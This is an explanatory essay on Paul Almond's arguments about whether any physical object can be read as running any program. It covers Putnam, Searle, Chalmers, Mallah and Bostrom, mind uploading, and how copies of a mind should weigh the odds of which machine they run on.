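# Paul Almond on computation, interpretation and the substrate of minds

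## The problem Almond took up: can any object be read as running any program?

Paul Almond is a British writer on artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind. In a series of seven essays, "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value", he asked what makes it true that a physical object is running a particular program, and whether the answer also determines which objects have minds. Around 1990, the American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already argued that, under a suitable description, even a rock or a wall runs a complicated program. Philosophers who think that minds are programs have mostly looked for the mistake in that argument. Almond accepted its conclusion and argued in 2009 that every interpretation counts, though some count more than others.

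Almond wrote as an outsider, with no university post, and had worked as a programmer and a teacher of computing. In the comments on steven0461's *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), a Less Wrong post that recommended his essays, he described himself as "just someone who has an interest in these issues". In the interview *Paul Almond* (2007), he told Norm Nason that at about five he had asked whether a computer could think like a person, and had heard that such a machine would need to be the size of a town. He got his first computer at 12 and taught himself to program.

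On the website Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik keeps a page of links to archived copies of Almond's work. The seven essays have these titles:

1. Substrate Dependence
2. Extra Information About Substrate Dependence
3. The Problem of Arbitrariness of Interpretation
4. The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View
5. Cryptic Ontology
6. Further Justification
7. Convergence on the Mathematical Universe

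Almond's site has been offline since 2013, as Tomasik noted in a later comment under steven0461's post. Almond also argued for his position in that comment thread, and discussed the underlying problem when he interviewed Searle.

### Programs, states and interpretations

A program here is a set of rules that determines which state follows which, where a state is one of the conditions the program can be in. A very small program might have two states, A and B, and two rules, that A leads to B and that B leads to A. Computer scientists call a program with a finite number of states a finite-state automaton.

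Suppose a warning light flashes on and off, and "lit" stands for A and "dark" for B. This rule is an interpretation, which maps the light's physical states onto the program's states. Under this interpretation the light goes A, B, A, B, as the program requires, so it implements, or runs, the program. A pendulum also implements the program if "left" stands for A and "right" for B.

The light and the pendulum have little in common physically. Philosophers call the material or machine that runs a program its substrate, and they use the term "multiple realizability" for the possibility of running the same program on many substrates. Substrate independence is the stronger claim that whether a thing has a mind depends on which program it runs, not on what runs it.

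Somebody had to choose the interpretation. With a flashing light the choice looks harmless because "lit" and "dark" are the obvious states, but Putnam's argument depends on picking states that nobody would think of.

### Putnam's theorem

Putnam published the argument as a theorem with a proof in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. David Chalmers quotes the proof and works through it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

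Putnam began by arguing that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, where the total state includes every physical detail. His reason was that radiation and gravity from outside are always changing the object slightly. Chalmers thinks there may be exceptions, since outside influences could happen to cancel, but he grants the principle for the sake of argument.

Suppose we want to interpret a rock as running our two-state program between 12:00 and 12:03, going from A to B and back to A. We divide the time into three one-minute slots. We call the set of total states the rock passes through in the first minute s1, and the sets for the second and third minutes s2 and s3. The rock never repeats a total state, so no total state belongs to two sets. We then define a new physical state, a, which the rock is in whenever its total state is in s1 or s3, and another, b, which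 it is in whenever its total state is in s2. Finally, we interpret a as A and b as B.

| Time | Collection of total states | New physical state | Program state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | s1 | a | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s2 | b | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s3 | a | A |

The rock has now gone through A, B, A. Putnam's own example lasts seven minutes and goes ABABABA, but the method works for any length of time and any program. To get a program that goes A, B, C instead, we interpret s3 as a separate state, C. This changes how we group the rock's states without changing the rock.

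Chalmers considers and sets aside an objection many people will have, that "in s1 or s3" isn't a real state of a rock. He sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such a state, and the line would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

Putnam also needed *a* to cause *b*, not just precede it. He argued that a being who knew the laws of nature, the state of the rock and the outside influences on it could work out that *b* would follow. Chalmers disputes this step.

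The theorem covers programs that take no input. For programs with inputs and outputs, Putnam made the weaker claim that any object giving the right outputs for the inputs runs *every* program with that pattern of inputs and outputs. This is still an odd result. Chalmers imagines one device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another that tests whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. On Putnam's account, the first device runs the second device's program. If so, functionalism (the view that a mind depends on how a system's internal states work together) adds nothing to our understanding of minds beyond a description of outward behavior.

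### Searle's wall

Almond knew the argument through Searle, and a commenter on Less Wrong pointed out to him that Putnam's version was earlier and more rigorous. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He added that if the wall is big enough, it is running any program, including whatever program the brain runs. This claim is more modest than Putnam's theorem because it depends on the wall's size, and Searle offered no proof. The general idea that any physical object runs any program under some interpretation is called universal realizability.

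Searle did not put much weight on the claim that any object can be read as running any program. He thought a tighter definition of computation, one that required the right causal relations between states, could probably block it. He considered it a deeper problem that computation is observer-relative, meaning true of a thing only because of how people treat or describe it. In an interview with Almond (2009), he compared computation with money, which exists only because of people's attitudes. When someone enters 1+1 on a pocket calculator, only the electrical changes happen independently of us, and we interpret them as addition. Searle made an exception for a person who consciously adds 1 and 1, since that happens whatever anyone else thinks. He also denied that observer-relative means arbitrary. An object is a knife only relative to us, but we can't use just any object as a knife, because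 it has to be able to cut.

Almond put the point to Searle with an analogy. A Harry Potter novel can exist as ink on paper or as charges in a computer's memory, and most people would say the story is still there if somebody encrypts the file. But with a contrived enough decoding rule, the atoms of a desk also spell out the story. Almond then imagined a law of physics under which the gravitational constant changes when the density of novels in a region gets too high. The law is absurd because whether a region contains a novel depends on how an observer reads it. If programs were also observer-relative, a law that tied consciousness to them would be absurd for the same reason.

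Universal realizability and observer-relativity pose different problems for the view that a mind is a program. If every object runs every program, then a rock runs the one that is supposed to be your mind. As Shagrir puts it, the human and the rock then have the same functional organization, so that organization cannot be what gives only one of them a mind. Chalmers argues that anyone who grants Putnam's result must either accept minds nearly everywhere or give up the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. The problem of observer-relativity would remain even if rocks ran no interesting programs. Almond's summary in the interview was that we are conscious whatever anybody else thinks, so our minds can't consist in something that depends on other people's interpretations. Searle accepted the summary, with the reservation about knives.

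### Transitions that never happen

In the standard reply to Putnam, Chalmers argues that an object runs a program only if it would go on to the state we call B if it were in the state we call A, however it got there. Passing through the right states on one occasion is not enough.

The rock fails this test. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock would have warmed up and entered a total state that belongs to neither a nor b. Putnam's all-knowing being can rule this out only if it is told what the surroundings will do during the next minute, which Chalmers regards as cheating.

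The rock also fails to implement rules that never come into play. If our program had a third state, C, with the rule that A follows C, an engineer building a light to this design would have to give it a third condition, perhaps half-lit, from which it would become fully lit. The light would need this condition even if it never entered it. The interpretation of the rock matches none of the rock's states to C, so Putnam has matched only one run of the program, which Chalmers calls a trace, rather than the program itself.

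Chalmers then shows how to get around his own objection. He supposes that the object contains a clock, which is any part that steps reliably through a series of states regardless of what happens outside it, and a dial, which is any part that stays where it is put. We can write [2,1] for "clock at 2, dial at 1". The dial is in fact at 1, so we interpret [1,1], [2,1] and [3,1] as A, B and A. We then interpret [1,2], [2,2] and [3,2], which never occur, as C, A and B. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through C, A and B, as the program's rules require. If the clock doesn't run out, we can continue this way and make every transition follow the rules, including those that never happen. So any object with a clock and a dial runs every program that takes no input, and many ordinary objects have both.

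Chalmers concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. They have a single track, like a videotape of somebody's life. Adding inputs only partly solves this, because an object that also records all its inputs will run every program with the right outward behavior. He therefore turns to what he calls combinatorial-state automata. Each state is a list of values, and each value must correspond to a separate region of the object. The rules have to hold for every combination of values, so the regions must influence one another as the program specifies, which the parts of a rock don't do.

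Chalmers found a loophole even in this definition. One can still cheat with an object in which every part records the condition of every other part at each step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. No such object will ever exist, but Chalmers thought the definition should exclude it and left others to fix it.

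Chalmers agrees that we choose which program to mention when we describe an object, since most objects run several. But whether the object runs that program depends on what would cause what, not on us. This seems a good answer to Searle as far as minds are concerned. Someone who thinks that minds are programs needs the causal pattern to be real, and can accept Searle's point that calling it "computation" is our doing.

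### Restricting the interpretations

Jacques Mallah, a medical physicist, thought the loophole was worse than Chalmers supposed. His *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives the example of a weighing scale and a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before. Some of the weights are put on the scale, each in a separate place. If a weight counts as a one when present and a zero when absent, the weights represent a binary number, which the pointer shows. Each pointer position is then interpreted as "prime" or "not prime", whichever is correct. Under that interpretation the scale tests numbers for primality and meets Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, even though all the arithmetic was done in constructing the interpretation.

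Mallah's remedy limits what we can infer from the physical facts behind each part of a program's state. The exact physical condition that we interpret as one value on the list must not reveal the earlier values that produced that value, beyond what the value itself reveals. It also must not reveal the other values on the list at the same moment. The scale breaks the first rule because the pointer's exact position reveals every weight. The clock and dial break both rules because together they reveal everything.

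Mallah acknowledges that these rules also exclude some systems that ought to count. In a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, for example, the lit lamp's row and column seem like two separate facts, but the second rule forbids treating them as two values because both depend on the same lamps. Mallah adds exceptions for this and other kinds of cases. The exceptions are sensible, but they rely on a prior sense of which structure is really in the object and which comes from the interpretation, and that is close to what the rules were meant to settle.

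### Bishop's objection

Chalmers and Mallah both rely on what an object *would* have done in other circumstances. Mark Bishop tries to do without this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers. He claims only that, over a limited time, every open system goes through the trace of a program running on one particular input, which Chalmers had more or less granted already. Bishop also argues that a trace should be enough for experience.

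Mallah sets out the thought experiment behind this, in which a device replaces one small part of a conscious brain and plays back exactly the signals that part was about to send. The rest of the brain carries on as before, so the person notices nothing. Other parts are then replaced in the same way until only playback devices are left. If a person who can notice no change has undergone none, and if consciousness doesn't vanish all at once at some particular replacement, then the collection of devices is as conscious as the original brain. Yet it would not respond properly to any other input, because it has only the trace of one run and none of the unused branches.

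If that is right, anyone who thinks that minds are programs has a problem. Keeping the requirement about unused branches makes a person's experience depend on machinery that never does anything, but without it, a rock can once more be read as running any program. Chalmers knew of a related argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, and said in a footnote that it needed separate treatment.

Mallah keeps the requirement. He points out that idle parts are still subject to the laws of motion, even when the forces on them cancel, so they are not inactive in quite the sense the objection requires. He also discusses a computer with a monitor that would correct it if it ever departed from a set sequence, though it never does. Strictly speaking, the computer and monitor together would not follow the program's unused branches, because the monitor would intervene. Mallah recommends leaving the monitor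 out of the interpretation and treating its behavior as a fixed input, so that the computer still counts as running its program.

The playback brain is harder to deal with. Mallah won't say that the person notices a change, since the mind would then register something the brain does not, and he finds a sudden loss of consciousness implausible. The remaining option is to reject the inference from "the person notices no change" to "nothing has changed". But then a person's experience could fade gradually while they sincerely reported that all was well. Rejecting the inference would also undermine a well-known argument *for* conscious machines, in which neurons are replaced one at a time with working substitutes, because that argument depends on the same inference.

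## Uploads and copies, 2006 to 2009: why Almond thought the hardware matters

An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain that would continue that person's mind. In 2006 Almond wrote about uploading as if the machine made no difference, but by 2009 he thought an upload had reason to care about the machine it ran on. In *Indirect Mind Uploading*, Almond (2006) looked for a way to avoid "staying dead" that people could start using at once. The essay appeared first on his website and then in the *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*.

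The usual proposal for uploading a mind is to scan a brain in fine detail and run the resulting model on a computer, but nobody had a good enough scanner. Almond's alternative, which Alastair Reynolds had used in the novel *Revelation Space*, is to record as much of your life as you can, so that computers in some later century can work out what kind of brain would have behaved that way.

Almond asks us to imagine the set of all possible human minds. If a computer picks a mind from this set at random, that mind will have little in common with yours. Restricting the choice to minds that could have come from living in your surroundings rules out medieval minds and minds that remember flying dragons, but still leaves a random person of the twenty-first century. If the mind must also fit your school report from the age of eleven, your letters, bank statements and diary, each item removes more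 candidates. Almond also recommends audio and video recordings and, for ambitious people, pulse readings, a DNA sample and occasional brain scans.

To test a candidate, the computer would run a model of the brain inside a model of the world around it and check whether the two together reproduce the recordings. There are far too many candidates to check one at a time, and more than one might pass. Almond therefore suggested starting with several vague descriptions of the person and estimating, for each, how many complete minds fit both the description and the recordings. The computer would keep the description with the most such minds, add detail, and repeat. The finished model would relive the recorded life up to its last moment. Somebody would then connect it to the real world or a virtual one, and it would continue from there.

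Almond was careful about calling this survival. He thought that the process might copy a person's identity "to a significant degree", and that there "may be good grounds" for regarding yourself as still alive afterwards. Both claims assume that a computer can be conscious and that enough similarity preserves a person's identity. To support the second assumption, he asked how different from you someone could be if they had said everything you said for years, with the same pauses and gestures. They could perhaps be quite different in places, since a thought that never affected anything you did leaves no trace in the recordings. Almond accepted that the match would be imperfect, and he would have preferred a brain scan if a safe and reliable one existed.

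If similarity is what matters, though, several things can continue the same person at once. Almond pointed out that the search would probably involve running very many trial versions of you in simulated worlds. He added that an "extremely paranoid speculation" about your current status might then occur to you, presumably that you are already one of them.

### Which computer are you on?

The first essay of "Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value" seriously poses a question similar to the 2006 joke. An upload runs on several computers and wonders which one it is on. In the thread under steven0461's post, a commenter called loqi quoted Almond's question, "How likely is it that you are in Computer A, B or C?", and his answer that the more redundancy an implementation has, the more likely it is to be the one causing your experiences. Redundancy here means extra hardware doing the same work, so that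 a machine could lose some parts and still run the program.

If Almond is right, the substrate matters to an upload in a way the upload could never detect. Even if two computers were running exactly the same thoughts at the same moment, the upload should think it more likely that it is on the one that uses more hardware for each step.

loqi thought that the question had no meaning. A computer has a location, but a mind doesn't. If A, B and C all run the same mind and interact with the outside world in the same way, the mind is on all three. "On A" and "on B" then don't exclude each other, so there is nothing to divide the probability between. It would be like asking which copy of a newspaper a story is really in.

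Almond replied that he had dealt with this in the second essay by letting the simulations have different futures. Suppose a billion and one computers are each running a simulation of you in front of a closed box. In a billion of the simulations, all identical, the box contains a red ball. In the other one, it contains a blue ball. You know all this, and you know that you are one of the simulations, but you haven't opened the box. What color do you expect to see?

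If every simulation counts, the odds are a billion to one in favor of red. Some people think identical copies don't count, which leaves only two programs and makes the odds 50/50. Almond thought you should expect red, and gave loqi three reasons for rejecting 50/50.

The first is that the 50/50 answer is sensitive to tiny changes. Almond mentioned this in the thread without explaining it, because loqi had already read about it in the second essay, but an example is easy to construct. Suppose a fault flips one unimportant bit in each red-ball computer, a different bit every time. There are now a billion different red-ball programs, and the odds change from 50/50 to a billion to one, although none of the simulated people could notice any difference.

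Almond next argued that it's hard to say where a program starts and ends. A room with a computer in it is, trivially, a simulation of itself. We could therefore treat each computer's surroundings as part of its program, and since no two rooms are exactly alike, all billion programs would be different.

Finally, different voltages can represent the same bit. One computer might represent a bit with 11.964 volts in a certain switch, while another uses 11.985 volts. We normally ignore the difference, but we could interpret the two machines as simulating two computers with different voltages in their switches.

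The points about rooms and voltages rely on a very broad idea of what a program is. loqi objected that if such differences count, identity means nothing except for exact physical states. A defender of 50/50 could count experiences instead of programs, since nobody feels a voltage, but small differences would still change the odds. If each simulated person sees a speck of dust in a slightly different place, there are a billion different experiences and the odds jump again. loqi accepted that conclusion and found it strange but not troubling.

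### Combining and splitting computers

Counting every computer has a similar weakness. Almond said in the thread that the main argument of his essays had been about how combining computers affects the odds, and that it didn't depend on Searle's wall. Suppose we join the billion red-ball computers, wire to wire and switch to switch, into one very thick computer that runs the same program. If we count computers, there is now one for each color, so joining them has changed the odds from a billion to one to 50/50. If the odds depend on redundancy instead, they stay at a billion to one.

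| Red-ball computers | Odds of red, counting computers | Odds of red, counting different programs | Odds of red, weighing by redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion, all identical | A billion to one | 50/50 | A billion to one |
| A billion, each with a different stray bit | A billion to one | A billion to one | A billion to one |
| The identical billion, joined into one | 50/50 | 50/50 | A billion to one |

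Only the last column is the same throughout. That's an attraction of Almond's rule, but it assumes that joining the computers makes no difference to the minds on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the opposite operation, splitting one computer into two, and his case suggests that joining them does make a difference.

Bostrom first argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences rather than sharing one. If a copy added no experience, there would be nothing wrong with copying a brain in severe pain. His second argument, about evidence, resembles Almond's ball case. If the universe is infinite, every possible experience occurs somewhere, including measuring the background radiation of space and getting the wrong temperature. A reading of 2.7 kelvin is evidence that the temperature is 2.7 kelvin only because, when that is the true temperature, far more observers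 get 2.7 than, say, 3.1. If identical experiences counted as one, the two readings would be about equally common whatever the true temperature.

Bostrom then imagines a copper-wired computer running a simulated mind. He slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthways through the middle of one wire, along a plane that no current happens to cross. Then he cuts through the insulation and moves the two halves of the wire far apart, adjusting the power so that each half has the same current and voltage as the original wire. After he does this to every part of the machine, there are two computers and two streams of experience.

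The second stream must have begun when the insulation was added, because drawing an imaginary plane can't have started it and moving the halves apart only separates things that were already independent. The insulation left the path of every current unchanged, but it changed what would have happened in other circumstances. Before, if something had blocked the top half of a wire, the current would have gone around the obstacle through the bottom half. Afterwards, each half could have behaved differently from the other.

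This is hard to reconcile with Almond's rule about redundancy. For Bostrom, a computer has one mind however thick its wires are. He also describes a machine in which every component has a twin, but the outputs of each pair merge before they reach the next pair. The machine is highly redundant but has only one stream of experience, because a single component does too little to produce any experience by itself. On this view, joining Almond's billion computers without insulation would turn a billion minds into one, and the odds ought to change.

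Imperfect insulation complicates Bostrom's own answer. He considers a single computer with unreliable parts. If each part gives the right output 99 percent of the time, the chance of no errors over 1,000 steps is about 1 in 23,000, so an error-free run will happen occasionally. We can then make the parts less and less reliable and consider only the error-free runs at each stage. Once the outputs are pure chance, the computer isn't running the program, even when its outputs happen to match. Bostrom finds it implausible that all the experience vanishes at one exact level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity falls smoothly, so that a computer might have 0.85 of a mind. There would be less experience, but it wouldn't be any fainter for the person having it.

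Bostrom allows that in such cases it may instead be indeterminate whether the program runs. He says that we could then adopt fractions of a mind as a more precise version of our ordinary concept.

Almond wanted a similar quantity. He told loqi that a mind's "measure", his term for its weight in the odds, matters statistically but doesn't change how anything feels. He and Bostrom could therefore agree that minds come in amounts. But for Bostrom the amount depends on how reliable the parts are and how independently the copies can run, and extra parts alone don't increase it.

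### Does there have to be an answer?

The ball case didn't persuade loqi. Until the box opens, all the simulations have the same experiences, so loqi saw no reason to identify with only some of them, and expected to see both a red ball and a blue one. Almond had tried to rule out this answer by stipulating that the copying is already over and that you are one of the results, but that doesn't help much against someone who thinks "you" refers to all of them.

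On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik discusses a smaller case that shows what such a person might do in practice. One copy of an upload runs in a blue room and two run in a red room. All three have the same inputs, and none can see the color of its room. Tomasik suggests that it may be better to think of "I" as all three copies together than as one of them, at least until something makes them diverge, such as the payment of winnings from a bet on the color. He recommends betting on red, because two of the three copies will then win. The more obvious reasoning also favors red, since you could be any of the three and so have a 2/3 chance of being in the red room.

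The two ways of thinking even give the same price for the bet. Suppose each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if its room is red. The copies will all decide the same way, and if they buy, they will collect $2 in total for three tickets. Each ticket is therefore worth up to about 67 cents, which is also what someone who believed they had a 2/3 chance of being in the red room would pay.

This weakens the ball case as an argument for Almond. Most of us would bet on red, but that may be because we want as many copies as possible to win. It doesn't follow that there is a fact about which simulation you are. Tomasik denies that such questions have a fundamentally right answer and treats the reasoning as a strategy for making decisions. Almond's argument requires that the odds determine what you should expect to see, even when there's nothing to bet on.

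### The Chinese Chat Room

Almond also had a doubt about substrate independence unrelated to counting copies. It concerns Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He argues that even if the man memorized the rules and worked in an open field, he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. A common reply is that the man's head would then contain a second mind, which does understand Chinese.

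In his interview with Searle, Almond (2009) told a story that made him uneasy about this reply. Elizabeth, a computer scientist, believes that anything running the right program has a mind. After a loss, she befriends Alan in an internet chat room. Alan says he is an AI program on a university supercomputer. She visits unannounced and finds Fred, a student who has been making Alan up for fun. Later Alan comes back online and apologizes. He argues that Fred's brain must be running some process that produces Alan's behavior, so he is real, whatever Fred thinks. He says he wasn't lying about the supercomputer, because he believed it, and asks whether "the little matter of a substrate" should ruin a friendship.

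Almond expected most people to reject this argument, including those who agree with Elizabeth about programs. Searle responded that the right behavior doesn't imply a mind and that Alan doesn't exist.

The story may have less to do with the substrate than Almond thought. Someone playing a part can use their own knowledge and feelings to work out what the character would say, so we have little reason to think Fred's brain is running a complete second mind. Elizabeth can reject Alan for that reason and still believe that the right program would have a mind on any hardware.

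In his introduction to the story, Almond said he didn't quite accept "Strong AI", Searle's name for the view that the right program is enough for a mind, because he thought the substrate had to matter at least "in some kind of statistical sense". He also regarded the mind as a physical, emergent property of the underlying system. This puts him between Searle, who held that a program alone is never enough, and those who think the hardware makes no difference.

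### Switching machines off

The disagreement has practical consequences for an upload. Almond asked loqi to imagine running on a billion identical machines, 90 percent of which are about to be turned off. If every machine counts equally, loqi has a 90 percent chance of being on one that is turned off. Almond compared this with quantum suicide, a thought experiment that assumes every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. Someone arranges to die in most of these worlds and expects to find themselves only in the ones where they live. loqi agreed that the cases were similar but thought that turning off surplus copies would only leave fewer of them to find.

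Whether the upload should be afraid depends on more than the 90 percent figure. By the standard of *Indirect Mind Uploading*, you are still alive if something with your memories and personality continues to exist. You could therefore be on a machine that stops and still survive, because 100 million others would still be running a mind with your memories and personality. The switch-off would still affect what you should expect to see. If these machines are the ones with the red ball, the odds in favor of red drop from a billion to one to 100 million to one, so blue becomes about ten times as likely.

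Engineers could also remove most of a machine's redundant parts while the program runs. By Almond's rule, the upload would feel no change, but it would then be less likely to be on this machine than on an untouched one running the same program. Bostrom would see no loss if the parts had never been insulated from one another and the remaining ones stayed reliable. If the removed parts had formed a separate computer, however, removing them would, in his view, end a stream of experience, which would matter morally even though an identical one continued.

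Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, also holds that minds that work in the same way can differ in how much experience they have, and argues that a realistic digital emulation of a brain would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the brain. If so, people who moved from their brains to such a machine would lose most of their experience but still say they felt exactly as before.

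## Almond's answer in 2009: every interpretation counts, but not equally

In his March 2009 interview with Searle, Almond used a Harry Potter story hidden in the atoms of a desk to show how much depends on interpretation. He chose novels because he thought they were very like programs. At any moment a computer is in one state, much as a book contains one text. The computer also has rules for getting from each state to the next, so we can think of it as a story with instructions for rewriting itself, and of a book as a very limited computer that never leaves its first state.

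Almond took the desk example further, arguing that we needn't match atoms to letters. One Chinese character can replace several English letters, so we could invent a language in which the whole desk is a single symbol, and define that symbol as the full text of a Harry Potter novel. The desk then needs no structure resembling the book's, because the definition contains the story.

Searle liked the analogy. He said that on the usual definitions even the pen on his desk is a computer, with the one-step program "stay there". But he added that we want a program to give a machine causal powers it wouldn't otherwise have, and that requiring these powers would stop walls and desks from running every program. His deeper objection, that computation is observer-relative, would remain. Because of it, he called the theory that minds are programs incoherent rather than false.

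Almond told Searle that his views didn't quite match this. In his essays he kept universal realizability, which Searle thought was easy to get rid of. To avoid depending on any particular observer's interpretation, Almond considered all possible interpretations together.

### Counting the ways to find a mind

The third essay in Almond's series, which Tomasik quotes in part on Reducing Suffering, is about the arbitrariness of interpretation. Almond wrote that a small piece of wall runs any algorithm we like under a complex enough interpretation, and that even a single electron in the wall does. Tomasik isn't sure about the electron, because definitions of running a program usually require a separate physical state for each state of the program. The electron, like the desk treated as one big symbol, counts as running a program only if we drop that requirement.

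Almond treated an interpretation as a program, called a detection algorithm or detector, that takes a description of a physical system and outputs the algorithm found there. A detector for an ordinary computer can be fairly short, since it can read high voltage as 1 and low voltage as 0 everywhere, but a detector that finds a mind in an electron must already contain practically the whole mind.

All these detectors count, but most of them won't find any given mind. In the thread under steven0461's post, Almond said that the harder a mind is to find, the less measure it has, since a smaller share of all possible detection algorithms will find that mind or one like it. If you could be either of two minds, you should think you are more likely to be the one with more measure.

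Almond expected that if a short detector finds a mind, many other detectors will find it too. To see why, we can write detectors as strings of bits and suppose that the computer ignores everything after the end of a complete program. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits. If one mind has a detector of 5 bits (real ones would be far longer), the other 15 bits can be anything, so 32,768 of the strings find that mind. If another mind needs a detector of 15 bits, only 5 bits are free, and 32 strings find it. The first mind's share of the strings is 1,024 times as large. With strings of 30 bits, both counts go up by the same factor and the shares don't change. Almond likewise said that there were "no absolute numbers" here and that we should think in terms of density.

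In this example, each extra bit in a mind's detector halves that mind's weight. The halving rule is only an illustration, not Almond's own formula, and a full count would include detectors that find the same mind by other methods. But we can use the rule to put numbers on a new version of the ball case that Almond described in the thread. There are just two simulations of you, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one. Somebody has made the blue-ball mind slightly harder to find, so its detector is 10 bits longer. The odds of red are then 1,024 to 1, and the chance of blue is just under 0.1 percent.

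Counting detectors also seems to give the results about redundancy that Almond wanted. If a billion computers are running the same mind, a detector could pick out any one of them. If we join them into one very thick computer, a detector can still read any one of a billion strands in each wire. Since 2^30 is about a billion, a billion copies would roughly make up for the 30 extra bits needed to find each one.

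### The mind that encrypts itself

Almond argues that even far-fetched interpretations count, although it would be simpler to exclude them. He imagines a mind in a virtual world, where the mind and its world are a single software package. The package encrypts itself in an endless series of steps, each of which makes it slightly harder to tell that a mind is there. Almond asks at what point the mind ceases to exist.

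SilasBarta, a commenter in the thread, suggested comparing the length of the detector with the length of the program it finds. Almond replied with the example of a mind whose program is 10^21 bits long. He asked whether this mind would be "enjoying a conscious existence" if a detector of 10^21 bits could find it, but suddenly cease to exist if the detector had to be one bit longer. He saw nothing special about that length as a cutoff.

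He made the same point with the two balls. As the blue-ball mind becomes harder to find, we keep asking you how strongly you expect to see blue. The table compares the halving rule with a rule that weights both minds equally until the blue one needs more than 15 extra bits, then ignores the blue one.

| Extra bits needed to find the blue-ball mind | Chance of blue if each bit halves the weight | Chance of blue with a cut-off after 15 bits |
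|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 50% |
| 16 | 0.0015% | 0% |

Almond thought that anyone who refused to grade the two minds would end up with "statistical incoherency". That's too strong, because the probabilities in the last column are consistent. The problem is that they drop from 50 percent to zero over a single bit, when nothing has changed for the person waiting to open the box.

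The length of a detector is also an odd way to judge how well a mind is hidden. Suppose the mind encrypts itself with a secret key. A detector could try every possible key until something orderly came out. This might take longer than the age of the universe, but the program is short and hardly grows as the key gets longer. If a detector counts whenever it would eventually succeed, a mind could become impossible to find in practice and still keep most of its measure.

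### What is doing the computing?

SilasBarta had first made a more basic objection, that you can match a wall to a word processor only by using an interpretation so complex that it *is* the word processor, with the wall as background noise. The interpretation also has to keep growing, because the molecules in the wall don't follow the program and every new moment needs a new rule. A PC's screen and graphics card, by contrast, keep using the same method to turn the contents of memory into text.

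Almond answered that a fixed interpretation is enough if we only want to say that a computation ran for 10 seconds. He added that a forced interpretation doesn't have to be based on noise. It could use real structure in an object that nobody would normally describe as running the program, and he asked where we would draw the line.

SilasBarta proposed drawing the line using mutual information, which is how much learning about one thing tells you about another. If observing the object tells you something about the program's results, the object is at least a partial implementation. Almond said he had held this view in the 1990s but had come to think it implied too much. Finding *your* mind in your brain also takes some detection algorithm, so you would have to conclude that you were "not all there". He also asked what partial existence would be like for the encrypted mind as the encryption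 got more extreme. Almond thought they agreed if SilasBarta only meant that you were less and less likely to be that mind.

I don't think they did, because SilasBarta's proposal can reach zero without a jump.

 

A detector can find any program in any object by ignoring the object and printing a stored copy of the program. The shortest detector is therefore never much longer than the program. For a 10^21-bit mind, using a working computer shortens the detector by nearly all of those bits. Using a heavily encrypted computer saves fewer bits, and using a wall saves none. If a mind's weight is proportional to the bits saved, going from one bit to none changes the weight by only one part in 10^21 of its maximum, so no mind with substantial weight suddenly vanishes. The wall has zero weight and still contains no mind.

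SilasBarta came close to this in the thread, saying that if your detector is 10^21 + 1 bits long, the most likely explanation is that you wrote it one bit too long. SilasBarta also asked what Almond would make of a computer sold on condition that the buyer check every answer by hand. Almond said he would want his money back, but he would want it back just as much if the checking took one bit less than the computer's own program, and in fact well before that point. His reply is an objection to a sharp line but not to a sliding scale, since the computer's value to the buyer also falls gradually to nothing.

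So the encrypting mind gives us a reason to grade interpretations, but not necessarily in Almond's way. Bostrom's fractions of a mind, which depend on how reliable the parts are, also have no sharp cut-off. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who favors "a gradient distinction between more and less natural realizations", but only among systems with the right inputs and outputs, which most walls lack. Even if we agree to use the detector's length and never let the weight reach zero, many formulas are possible. If the red-ball and blue-ball detectors are 1,000 and 1,010 bits long, and the weight is one divided by the length, the odds of red are 1.01 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1.

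Almond's better argument is that his view needs fewer assumptions. To make 10^21 bits special, he said, "you pretty much have to postulate it". He took Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations, to limit what we accept as existing intrinsically, not the total amount of stuff. He compared this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens. He thought the razor counted against adding a special mechanism to remove the other outcomes. In the same way, minds in walls require no extra assumptions if they follow from the rule that covers minds in brains. How persuasive this is depends on whether counting detectors is as free of assumptions as it looks.

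### Found by whom?

loqi, who had argued with Almond about copies, doubted that it was. Someone so far away that no light from a wall has reached them can't discover anything about the wall, whatever algorithm they use. A mind might also encrypt itself and give the key to a few friends, who could then find it easily. When Almond said that there were more ways to find you in some situations than in others, loqi asked, "More ways for who to find you?"

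Almond's definition deals with this because it covers all possible detection algorithms, whether or not anyone can run them. But the friends' key raises a problem about what the detectors take as input. If the input describes only the mind's own computer, a detector has to include the key, which might be 256 bits long. If the input describes the whole room, and the key is on a note stuck to the screen, a shorter detector may be able to look it up, in which case writing down the key would make the mind exist more.

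*Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists three choices we must make before we can say which algorithm a system runs: which part of the world to separate from its surroundings, which inputs and outputs to attend to, and what its states mean. Almond's count includes every way of making the last two choices. It could also include every way of making the first if every detector started from a description of the entire universe, but then he would have to accept the result about the password.

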